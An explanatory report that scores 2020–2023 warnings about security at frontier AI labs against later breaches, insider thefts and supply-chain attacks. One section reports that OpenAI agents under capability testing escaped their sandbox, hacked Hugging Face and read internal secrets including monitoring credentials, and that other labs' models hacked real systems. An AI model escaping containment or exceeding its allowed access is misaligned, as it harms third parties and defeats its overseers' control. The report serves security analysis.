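# How 2020–2023 warnings about security at frontier AI labs fared against later evidence

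## What did the warnings of 2020 to 2023 predict?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the best capability of the day. Their most valuable possessions are files and know-how, which a thief can copy without removing anything. Between 2020 and 2023, a small number of people concerned about the risks of advanced AI, several of whom worked at or close to these labs, warned in essays, memos and interviews that the labs could not protect their work from a capable thief, and that theft would make AI development more dangerous. These warnings can now be checked against later evidence, including a 2023 break-in at OpenAI, criminal cases against insiders and the rapid rise of Chinese developers.

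The warnings are hard to check because few of them were strictly forecasts. Most were appeals, usually for more people in security jobs, and the predictions made in support of them nearly always lacked a date and often lacked a probability.

### What a thief could take

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A fairly ordinary amount of software combines the weights with the user's text to produce a reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer.

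Model weights are tempting to steal because they cost far more to make than to use. According to a footnote in *Supporting Security of Large AI Models Against Theft* (2023), a memo to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one successful training run of GPT-3 reportedly took dozens of terabytes of data and millions of dollars of computing. The finished model takes up less than a terabyte and runs on rented machines for under $40 an hour. The memo also cited an estimate that the best models of 2030 might cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, or more than a billion. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, said on its podcast in 2022 that such models might be only a few gigabytes in size and run on ordinary laptops. That fits the small models of the time better than the large ones. GPT-3's weights, at two bytes each, come to about 350 gigabytes, though that still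 fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can see the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. They can do none of this with a copy on someone else's hardware. The thief can also easily make more copies, so even an arrest would not establish how many exist. In a 2023 interview that appears in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said that the thief can go on training the model and so undo whatever the developer did to make it behave well.

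In early 2023, Meta gave outside researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within days someone put the model online. This was a leak, which is the release of material by someone who received it legitimately, whereas theft means taking weights or secrets without any right of access. The developer loses control of the model in both cases, but a leak does not confirm a prediction of theft.

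Besides model weights, thieves may want technical secrets, which are unpublished knowledge about how to build AI, such as training methods, chip designs and data-centre software. Both go out of date, but stolen weights can be used immediately, while technical secrets are useful only to people with the skills to apply them. Nova DasSarma, the lead systems architect at Anthropic, whose job included computer security, explained these limits of technical secrets to 80,000 Hours on 31 March 2022, a few weeks after hackers stole data from the chip designer Nvidia. She thought a rival who bought the stolen files would still need a first-rate team of chip engineers and a steady supply of newer files, since Nvidia would have moved on to its next generation before the copy reached production. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, had looked up Nvidia's share price when he heard of the theft and found that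 it had not moved.

### Who gave the warnings

The argument was already in print in 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser, both on the staff of Open Philanthropy, published a post to persuade people worried about global catastrophes to train in information security. They wrote that leading AI projects would "likely be targets of increasingly sophisticated and well-resourced cyberattacks" by states and others. Unless skilled security teams stopped the attacks, they thought it likely that malicious or careless people might steal very advanced AI and be the first to deploy it, and that races between AI projects might get worse. They called this a common view among people who had studied the question for some years. Their only dated forecasts were about demand for security experts in jobs of this kind. They estimated current demand at roughly 3 to 15 people, thought it more likely than not that it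 would exceed 25 within ten years, and found more than 75 at least "plausible" if AI projects grew and attacks on them intensified sharply. Those forecasts can be checked in 2029, but they don't cover how often thefts would occur.

The warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are harder to date. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets out what a company would need before anyone should trust it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It was published on 30 May 2022 but written in 2017. MIRI's staff tried several times to revise it, never liked the result, and released it more or less as it was. In the comments, his colleague Rob Bensinger quoted a 2017 MIRI summary that listed strong operational security among the conditions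 for an "operationally adequate" project and stated that no existing project met all the conditions. A better guide to Yudkowsky's views in the period is a written question-and-answer session he held with invited researchers in September 2021. In it, he described a way AGI might spread, in which one lab builds it, foreign intelligence services steal the code, and those services then steal it from one another.

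The fullest warning was a May 2022 essay by Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI policy at the research centre GovAI. It covered both why states would want a lab's work and why labs would struggle to stop them. Most of the wording that later events can test comes from this essay, which gave no dates or numerical probabilities. DasSarma's interview dates from the same spring.

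Karnofsky also discussed security in his essays of 2022 and 2023. *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes in early 2023, listed strong security among the few things he thought AI companies should put first. The CISA memo followed on 15 April 2023. It carries less weight than its format suggests, because its author wrote it for a class at Georgetown University, described it as rushed, and declined to endorse all of its claims with confidence.

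These people did not reach their views independently. Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked Ladish for comments on their post, and three years later Ladish and Heim thanked Muehlhauser for comments on theirs and took examples from his list of historical breaches. Ladish and DasSarma were colleagues. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and held shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their inside knowledge is a reason to listen to them, but much of the writing was also recruitment. Their agreement amounts to perhaps two separate opinions, with the student memo as a third.

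### The six claims

The warnings amount to six claims. Claim 1 is that frontier labs' defences were far too weak to stop a state attacker, meaning a hacking or spying operation that a government runs or backs. Ladish and Heim wrote that "the current measures are insufficient". They thought keeping out ordinary criminals would be difficult but manageable, while keeping out a state would be "extremely difficult". When Wiblin suggested to DasSarma that the state of the art in security was very bad, and that nobody had a reliable way to stop an advanced and well-funded thief, she answered that this was "kind of right".

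Her example was an attack on iPhones that required no action from the victim. The attackers sent a file that exploited the phone's image-decompression software, and they used that software's own operations to build a small working computer, which then delivered the spyware. Ladish and Heim used the same case. The spyware was Pegasus, a product of the Israeli firm NSO Group that cost state customers millions of dollars. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team in 2022 had consisted of himself and Ben Mann, both part-time. These claims described the situation at the time, were made with little hedging, and needed no dates.

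Claim 2 is that staff can be tricked or disloyal, so even attackers of modest means could succeed. Ladish and Heim called human operators "generally the weakest part of a computing system". They described how thieves trick a developer into giving up a password, take over the phone number that receives security codes, or talk a help desk into resetting an account. DasSarma agreed that social attacks work best, and added that the victim need not be important and could be someone in operations or a guard who connects to the office wifi. The evidence that attackers of modest means could succeed was the 2020 takeover of prominent Twitter accounts, probably by teenagers, and the Nvidia theft, where Ladish and Heim saw only "first hints" that teenagers were again responsible. On disloyalty, Yudkowsky imagined in 2021 a company where 150 people knew the important ideas and every system administrator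 could reach the code. Some of them would talk over a beer, and others would copy the files once AGI was visibly close, though he said he might be mistaken. Nearly all of this is conventional wisdom about computers in general, which these writers applied to AI labs.

Claim 3 comes closest to a proper forecast. Ladish and Heim thought it "quite likely that state actors will increasingly target organizations developing AGI", and gave three reasons: AI might soon bring military advantages, the labs held valuable commercial property, and people already saw AGI as a strategic prize. They also cited a precedent from 2011 to 2013, when Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies and stole designs. But they thought the risk depended on how governments saw AI, and a government that considered AGI too remote to matter might spy on somebody else. They also considered chip and software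 suppliers and AI policy researchers likely targets. The CISA memo gave a more concrete motive, that US export controls on advanced chips would make it harder for China to train its own large models and so more attractive to steal finished ones. The word "increasingly" makes the forecast hard to test, because nobody had published a count of attacks on labs in 2022 against which to measure an increase.

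The most dramatic prediction, that thieves would steal model weights (claim 4), has the thinnest support in these texts. Ladish and Heim said only that China "could plausibly be interested in stealing language models like GPT-3". The memo's author expected hackers to try, but not necessarily to succeed. Yudkowsky took the theft of code almost for granted, but only if somebody had already built AGI. DasSarma came closest to predicting the theft of model weights. When Wiblin suggested that anything so valuable should often be expected to end up stolen, she called that "a good expectation to have" but added that it might not be what actually happened. She also gave the only probability of theft, at most 50 per cent within one year, but it was for a piece of control software at Hofvarpnir Studios, a small non-profit she had co-founded to provide computing for academic researchers. Asked about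 the past, she could not think of a stolen model, but said that any victim would have kept quiet.

Claim 5 is that theft would erode the leading developers' lead and sharpen the race. Karnofsky distinguishes cautious developers, who take the dangers seriously, from incautious ones, who want to deploy AI for their own gain. If the cautious are ahead, they can use some of their lead to make systems safe, but they lose that time if the incautious can steal their work. The CISA memo extended this argument to the United States and China, which might both neglect safety as the race tightened. Yudkowsky described a variant in which nobody has stolen anything yet, but the builders rush because they expect theft or an arms race if they wait. So the claim has two parts, that the follower catches up and that the leader hurries, and either could happen without the other. Every version is conditional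 on theft or the expectation of it, and the dangers of most concern in these warnings involve systems far more capable than any that existed in 2023.

Claim 6 concerns what adequate protection would take. Ladish and Heim argued that safe development would need "extraordinary information security effort", because a modern AI project has so many ways in. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each presumably with a laptop that an attacker could target. The core of the Linux operating system alone runs to more than 20 million lines of code, and a browser plug-in or an antivirus program could be quietly copying files. They added that even the Manhattan Project had failed to keep its secrets. They also warned that security was not "easy to tack on later", and Karnofsky wrote that building secure enough systems "could easily take years". DasSarma's account of how the US military develops its most sensitive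 software helps to explain why. The work takes place inside a guarded, shielded building that no outside device may enter, so engineers have to recreate there all the documentation and code libraries they would normally get from the internet, and check that nothing hostile came in with them. An organisation can lock away a small secret that it rarely uses, such as a master encryption key, behind a vault door and several key-holders. Weights are harder to protect this way because they are large and a company that sells access to its model uses them all day.

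### What critics answered in 2022

Objections soon appeared in the comments under Ladish and Heim's essay and in DasSarma's interview. Some directly affect what would count as a success for the warnings.

One reader accepted that stopping theft by states was extremely hard but thought it hardly mattered, since the share of capability-advancing research that passes between researchers through espionage "is quite low". Another asked which secrets were worth keeping, since researchers published most of their methods, and open versions of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 had followed soon after the originals. If this is right, claim 5 fails even where theft occurs, because rivals would have caught up anyway. The reply was that labs would probably publish less as their systems became more powerful, and that OpenAI had at first withheld the weights of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Both sides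 were guessing how open the field would remain, and the objection was strong for as long as the labs kept publishing.

Another commenter, who had worked at two of the largest American technology companies, went further than the warnings, arguing that a firm probably could not prevent attacks by a state without a state's help, since even the NSA and the CIA had failed to detect every mole. The commenter thought truly secure systems would need hardware and software designed in-house, no individual with full control of any machine, and approval for every change from more people than the number of moles feared. The large companies did part of this, for instance by writing their own low-level software for the hardware they bought. Smaller ones could get perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of the practical benefit by renting Google's services. The commenter added that security slows a company down, so the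 careful developer falls behind. Another reader thought that labs could keep out most attackers but not the best-resourced states, and looked to treaties or mutual deterrence to deal with those. The same reader pointed out that espionage could sometimes lower the danger, since a government that knows its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners.

Ladish and Heim conceded that an ordinary small or medium-sized technology company could not succeed against a state, and they called it an "untested hypothesis" whether an extraordinary effort could. So on claim 6 they committed to the size of the effort needed but left open whether it would work. Wiblin pressed the same point on Karnofsky in the 2023 interview, arguing that if the greatest security effort in history raised the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, China could still pay it. Karnofsky replied that difficult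 operations go wrong, that a delay of some months might give the leader time to build something better, and that stealing a model without being caught is much harder than just stealing it.

Wiblin also wondered whether many attacks that could happen never do, since he had expected a wave of cyberattacks around the Russian invasion of Ukraine and had not seen one. DasSarma disagreed about Ukraine, where an attack had disrupted communications out of Kyiv. Wiblin's general point still stands, because most of the warnings relied on lists of famous breaches as evidence, and those lists leave out the targets that nobody breached.

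### How to score them

Each claim gets one of four verdicts. It is confirmed if public evidence from someone in a position to know (a court, a government or the company concerned) shows that what it described happened in substance. It is partly confirmed if only part of that happened, or only a weaker version. It is contradicted if the opposite happened, or if evidence that should have surfaced by now has not. It remains open if the facts would probably stay secret whether or not it was true, because public evidence then cannot test it.

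How much credit a warning deserves depends on its wording. A forecast with no date can never be late, so it deserves little credit when it comes true. Claims 1 and 2 described conditions at the time, so they can be right or wrong but can't show foresight. Claim 5 is about cause and effect, so it fails if a rival closed the gap by its own work, even though the lead eroded. The absence of reported thefts counts against claim 4 only to the extent that the labs would have noticed a theft and told someone.

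| Claim | How firmly the authors put it | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Frontier labs' defences were far below what a state attacker would require | Flatly, as a description of the time | Outside assessments or company admissions to that effect; break-ins by attackers much weaker than a state | Evidence that labs protected their work about as well as governments protect secrets; documented state attacks that failed |
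| 2. People, whether tricked or disloyal, were the weakest point, so even attackers of modest means could succeed | Flatly, as a general rule about computers | Cases at frontier labs in which an employee took material or let a thief in, especially a thief with few resources | A record of incidents made up mostly of purely technical attacks, or of modest attackers who failed |
| 3. State attackers would increasingly target frontier labs | "Quite likely", no date, and only if states saw AI as strategic | State operations against labs that investigators have attributed, and that grew in number or seriousness after 2022 | Several years of good detection and open reporting with no such operations |
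| 4. Model weights would be stolen | As an expectation worth planning for, with no date and no probability for any lab | A statement by a lab, court or government that someone took a frontier model's weights without right of access | Hard to refute; the nearest thing would be years of strong detection and compulsory disclosure without a case |
| 5. Theft would erode the leading developers' lead and sharpen the race | Likely, if theft happened | A rival whose progress depended on stolen weights or secrets, and a leader that hurried because of it | Rivals that caught up through published research or their own work; a lead that survived known thefts |
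| 6. Adequate security would take extraordinary effort and would be hard to add late | Flatly on the effort, open on whether it would succeed | Labs that spend heavily on security for years and still cannot stop a state | A lab that reached that standard quickly, or with ordinary corporate spending |

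## Did outside attackers get into the labs?

At least one outside attacker got into a lab before the last of the warnings appeared. Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology. The public didn't learn of it until 4 July 2024, when the New York Times published a story that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The Times relied on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident.

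### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

The hacker took details from an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI therefore lost some technical secrets but not its model weights. Nobody has published what the hacker read, so outsiders cannot judge how valuable the secrets were. They could have ranged from passing thoughts to the main idea behind the next model.

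OpenAI's executives told staff about the break-in at a meeting in the company's San Francisco offices in April 2023. The board also heard about it, according to the Reuters summary in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*. The executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the intruder was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government, so they saw no danger to national security and did not report the break-in to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

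OpenAI's executives may well have been right that the hacker had no link to a government, but nobody outside the company has been in a position to check. Finding no link is much easier than showing that none exists, since governments sometimes hire freelance hackers or buy what they steal. The FBI could have obtained records from internet companies and compared the case with others, but OpenAI did not ask it to.

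If the executives were right that the hacker was one person working without a government, the case supports the part of claim 2 about attackers of modest means, since that person got hold of technical secrets at the best-known frontier lab. It doesn't support the idea that people are the weakest point, because the Times did not report how the hacker got in. The hacker might have tricked an employee, reused an old password or found a flaw in the software. The case supports claim 3, about state attackers, only if the executives were wrong, and then it would no longer show what a lone hacker can do.

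The break-in doesn't make the warnings good forecasts either, since Karnofsky's essay and the student memo came out around the time it happened and described a weakness that already existed. One smaller prediction came true. DasSarma said in 2022 that any company that had a model stolen would have kept quiet about it, and OpenAI kept quiet about a lesser loss for fifteen months.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

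The first public hint of the breach came from a former employee, a month before the Times story. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on ways to keep very capable AI under control. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or the most important algorithms. He showed it to some colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later there was what he called only a major security incident, which the Times identified as the forum break-in, and he then sent the memo to a couple of board members.

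The Times reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner sent his memo to OpenAI's board after the breach. He agrees, but says he had written it beforehand. If so, an employee had written that the defences were inadequate shortly before someone got through them. However, his memo was about foreign governments, and as far as OpenAI could tell, the intruder had no ties to one.

According to Aschenbrenner, the board pressed management about security, and management was angry with him. The human resources department gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him that it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, giving a leak as the reason. He had shared a paper of his own ideas on safety and security with three outside researchers, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He says that sharing such papers was normal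 practice at the time. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also says managers told him that they were dismissing him instead of warning him because he already had a warning for the memo.

OpenAI denies that it fired Aschenbrenner for raising security concerns. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had made since. The company had not answered an earlier request for comment from Transformer, for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report in The Information that the alleged leak went to journalists, whereas Aschenbrenner mentions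 only researchers.

No public document settles the matter. Aschenbrenner had reasons to tell the story as he did. He was starting an investment firm, and on the day of the interview he published essays that covered, among many other subjects, Chinese spying on AI labs. But he had also turned down equity worth close to a million dollars rather than sign the non-disclosure agreement that came with it, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. He complained that managers called security their top priority but would not accept the trade-offs that basic measures required. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". Both statements can be true, but the investment had not been enough to keep a hacker out of the staff forum.

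### The phishing campaign of 2024

In May 2024, attackers with apparent ties to China tried to get into OpenAI by phishing its employees, according to *SweetSpecter* (2024), a case study OpenAI published that October. Phishing means tricking a person into opening a harmful file or giving up a password. The attackers posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached an archive called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a document full of error messages while a hidden program gave the attackers control of the computer, allowing them to run commands, take screenshots and copy data.

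In its fuller report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), OpenAI called the campaign unsuccessful against both corporate and personal email addresses. It had contacted the employees and found that its existing filters stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes, but a company sees much less of its employees' private email. OpenAI learnt of the campaign when an outside source, which it did not name, reported that its own security team had seen the emails.

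How far this confirms claim 3 depends on who the attackers were and what they wanted. OpenAI, relying on an unnamed source's assessment, called them "a suspected China-based adversary", known to researchers as SweetSpecter. A group can work from China without working for the Chinese government, but this one had previously targeted political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, which looks more like spying than crime, and it was phishing governments around the world at the same time. OpenAI believed that nobody had publicly linked the group to an attack on an American AI company before. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, reported for Bloomberg that the attempt had revived fears that Beijing wanted American AI companies' secrets. Beijing may have wanted them, but information about OpenAI's users would also be valuable to a group with that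 record, and OpenAI did not claim to know the motive.

This is the clearest public case of a likely state attacker targeting a frontier lab's staff, and ordinary email filtering stopped it. That is only weak evidence against the bleaker warnings, because states do not use their best tools in every attempt, and a successful attempt would have been less likely to become public.

### Attacks through suppliers

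Attackers had more success with the third-party software that labs use. The May 2022 essay had listed software suppliers among the likely targets.

One example involves Axios, a widely used free code library unrelated to the news site. In late March 2026, according to OODA Loop, attackers took over a maintainer's account and published a malicious version, which an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran on 31 March. That process attaches the digital certificate that Macs use to recognise OpenAI applications as genuine. With a stolen certificate, a criminal could pass off malicious software as ChatGPT.

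In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI traced the cause to a mistake in its own settings. The process accepted whatever version a label pointed to, instead of one fixed version, and had no rule to wait before using newly published code. OpenAI concluded that the certificate had probably not been stolen, partly because of the order in which the steps ran, but replaced it anyway.

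Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) attributes the attack to people "believed to be linked to North Korea", so a state may well have been behind code that ran inside a frontier lab. The attack is not strong support for claim 3, however, because nothing in the public record suggests that the attackers were after AI. They poisoned a component used by a great many companies, including OpenAI, and OODA Loop reports that two security firms found traces of the attack in many other organisations. It also reports that researchers connect the attack with a North Korean group known for operations that make money.

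Six weeks later, a similar attack got further into OpenAI. A criminal group called TeamPCP added malicious code to TanStack, a collection of free code for building web pages, to steal programmers' passwords and access keys. It infected two OpenAI employees' computers. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the attackers had got into some of its internal code stores and taken a limited number of credentials, but no code. After the Axios incident, the company had begun installing protections that would have blocked the download, but these two computers had not yet received them.

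The French AI developer Mistral was another victim. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the attack to one developer's device, from which a self-spreading program published poisoned versions of Mistral's software packages that stayed online for about three hours. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the company confirmed that the criminals had compromised a system for managing its code, but said that they had not reached its core code or its research environments. The hackers claimed to have taken far more. Apostol reported in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* that they were offering to sell about 5 gigabytes from 450 internal code stores, but nobody had verified the claim. Both accounts may be far from the truth, since the hackers had a motive to exaggerate to attract a buyer and Mistral had a motive to play down the loss to its customers.

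### Unauthorised use of a restricted model

An outsider can also misuse a model without stealing it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model available only to selected users. According to The Next Web, a small group of other people started using it the same day. They belonged to a private chat channel for collecting information about unreleased models, and they proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

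The group needed little skill to get in. Fortune (2026) reported that one member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access. It then guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, which it knew from data that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

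The group could send requests to the model, as a customer does, but never had the weights. Anthropic could cut off this access, although the group still had it when Bloomberg reported the story. The group had apparently not used the model for attacks. The case still bears on claim 2, because Anthropic had restricted the model over the harm it could do if misused, and a chat group reached it by combining a contractor's login, an old breach at a supplier and a guess. DasSarma had warned in 2022 that the person who lets an attacker in does not have to be important.

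### OpenAI's own agents

AI agents, rather than human attackers, carried out the deepest publicly known intrusion into a frontier lab. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, on 9 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed earlier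 signs. In May a team had seen agents on the internet without permission, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to their attempts to complete the tests. In the following weeks Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The May 2022 essay described a developer who worries that a code-writing model of uncertain ability might be a security threat, but who thinks it is enough to run the model in a Docker container, a common way of separating one program from the rest of a computer. The essay argued that this developer had failed to think as a security engineer should. It was right to treat the model itself as a possible attacker and to identify misplaced trust in a simple barrier as the likely mistake. The other warnings mostly passed over both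 points.

It was advice about a habit of mind, however, and did not predict that a model would get out, let alone attack another company. Nor does it exactly describe OpenAI's error. The company had monitoring as well as the barrier, and the monitoring worked, but the people who saw the alarm judged that they need not act. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) as of security. None of the six claims covers this case, because all of them assume a human thief. The incident still bears on claim 1, since a human attacker with the same foothold and comparable skill could presumably have read the same secrets.

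### What fifteen months of silence implies

The cases with outside attackers differ in how the public came to hear of them.

| Case | Attacker | What the attacker got | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, early 2023 | A private individual, in the belief of OpenAI's executives | Details of AI design from staff discussions | Two anonymous sources, 15 months after OpenAI told its staff |
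| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group | Nothing, according to OpenAI | OpenAI's own report, five months after it received a tip |
| Axios component at OpenAI, March 2026 | A group with suspected links to North Korea | Probably nothing | OpenAI's own notice, after ten days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A private chat group that included a contractor | Use of the model | The group showed Bloomberg |
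| TanStack component at OpenAI and Mistral, May 2026 | The criminal group TeamPCP | Some credentials from OpenAI; a disputed amount from Mistral | Notices from both companies within days |

In 2023 OpenAI's executives asked whether the hacker had taken information about customers or partners. That test doesn't cover what the warnings were about. A company that used it to decide what to disclose could lose its technical secrets, or even a model's weights, and announce nothing, so the absence of reported weight thefts doesn't show that none happened. The labs' leaders at the time also didn't think a stolen model would do much damage. In June 2024 the Times asked Daniela Amodei, the company's president, whether Anthropic's latest technology could be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands, and she answered, "No, probably not". People who hold that view have little reason to report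 a theft that would embarrass them.

The notices of 2026 are an improvement to some extent. But both component attacks were already widely known, and OpenAI had to ask its Mac users to install new versions of its applications, which it could hardly have done in secret. The phishing campaign had failed, so describing it did the company no harm. In the agents' case, Hugging Face went public before OpenAI did. No frontier lab in these cases volunteered that an outsider had stolen its technical secrets, and the one theft of that kind became public through sources whom the company had not authorised to speak.

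One known case doesn't show that many such thefts have happened, because nobody knows what share of hidden breaches eventually reaches a reporter. OpenAI's whole staff knew about the break-in there, yet the press took fifteen months to find out, so labs can evidently keep such things quiet for a long time. But the story did come out, and a more serious theft would probably have upset more people and given them more reason to talk. By late 2026, a breach from 2023 had had three years to surface, while one from last spring had had only a few months. The lack of other reports is therefore fairly good evidence against other large, detected thefts in the early period, but poor evidence about recent ones.

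The lack of reported thefts is no evidence about thefts that the labs never noticed. OpenAI needed an outsider to tell it that a group was phishing its staff, and in June 2026 it misread an alarm from its own tools. The most capable state attackers work hard to leave no trace, so a lab with defences of that quality might have lost material to them without knowing it.

### Verdicts on claim 3 and on the outsiders in claim 2

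Claim 3, that state attackers would increasingly target frontier labs, is partly confirmed. In 2024, a group that resembled a state spying operation targeted OpenAI's staff. The North Korean case had a state link but wasn't a deliberate attack on AI, and no one has shown that a state was behind the 2023 hacker. The best-documented theft of AI secrets for China's benefit was by an insider, the Google engineer Linwei Ding. Two cases in two years, only one of them aimed at a lab, are not enough to show that attacks were increasing.

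This record could also be thin because states attacked the labs, successfully or not, without anyone announcing it. They clearly have the means. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about how Chinese hackers had used the company's systems to attack US government networks. Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, but the target was the government, so the case shows what such hackers can do, not whether they have attacked the labs. It therefore remains unclear whether the word "increasingly" in claim 3 is accurate.

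The evidence on outsiders also partly confirms Claim 2, and it is firmer. Attackers with modest resources did get in. A hacker, acting alone if OpenAI was right, took details of its technology, a criminal group took credentials from its code stores, and members of a chat channel used a model that Anthropic had tried to keep from the public. None of these attackers is known to have reached a frontier model's weights, and the worst outcome the warnings described was the loss of something that valuable.

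The 2022 prediction that attackers would get in by deceiving people has held up less well. The one documented attempt to trick a lab's employees failed, and it came from the attacker with the most resources. The successful attackers got in through poisoned code, a contractor's access and, in the 2023 case, a route OpenAI has never disclosed.

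## Did insiders steal AI secrets, and what did they take?

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, Google software engineer Linwei Ding spent about a year copying confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to his own online storage while arranging to work for start-ups in China. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, so this was a theft of technical secrets from a frontier lab. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. A judge later threw out half of the counts, but the convictions for theft stand, and Ding is appealing.

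### How Ding copied the files

Ding mainly used the Notes app on his company laptop to copy confidential material, according to a report on the trial by The Wire China. He opened confidential pages on Google's internal network and pasted text or screenshots from them into the app. On 21 May 2022 he converted 129 of these notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He did the same in each of the next two months, bringing the total to nearly 600. No automatic check stopped the uploads, perhaps partly because the files were PDFs of his notes rather than Google's original documents.

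Counts of what the former Google engineer took vary because some cover all the material and others cover only the trade secrets. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They claimed only 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he uploaded more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023.

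Google did not notice the uploads for more than eighteen months. The Wire China reports that in early December 2023, Google's security staff saw that Ding had uploaded 66 files. Because some contained information about employees, the staff suspected he was planning to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, denied having or wanting another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and Fuller closed the case. Three weeks later, someone told Google about a pitch Ding had given to investors in Beijing. Investigators then went through his laptop's activity logs, found hundreds of uploads, and contacted the FBI within days.

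Google was better placed to catch a thief than the young labs the warnings were about. It had specialist investigators and detailed logs at a time when Anthropic's security team, as Ladish recalled, consisted of two part-timers. But Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken the reasonable precautions that the legal definition of a trade secret requires, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and Google labelled its confidential material incoherently. The jury did not accept this argument, but if the lawyers' figure is right, Google protected those documents mainly against outsiders. A lab with a few hundred staff had fewer potential thieves, but a larger share of them probably worked close to the most valuable files.

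### What the documents covered

Ding took secrets about how to build the machines that train AI models, but he did not take a model. Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories and brought one theft charge and one espionage charge for each. According to the Justice Department, the documents described the design of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip, and of Google's systems built from TPUs and from graphics processing units, the more common kind of AI chip. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and the SmartNIC, a card that moves data quickly between machines.

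This knowledge is valuable because a modern AI model is too large for any single chip. A developer has to divide the training among thousands of chips, which can cut the time needed from years to possibly weeks, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents had let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer.

### What Ding wanted them for

Ding began copying around the time a Chinese company was recruiting him. In May 2022 he spoke by video with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that worked on data security. In June, The Wire China reports, Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and Ding accepted without leaving Google. In August Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered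 that the rules covered the documents, but not a person's knowledge after they had left the job. By then he had uploaded hundreds of documents.

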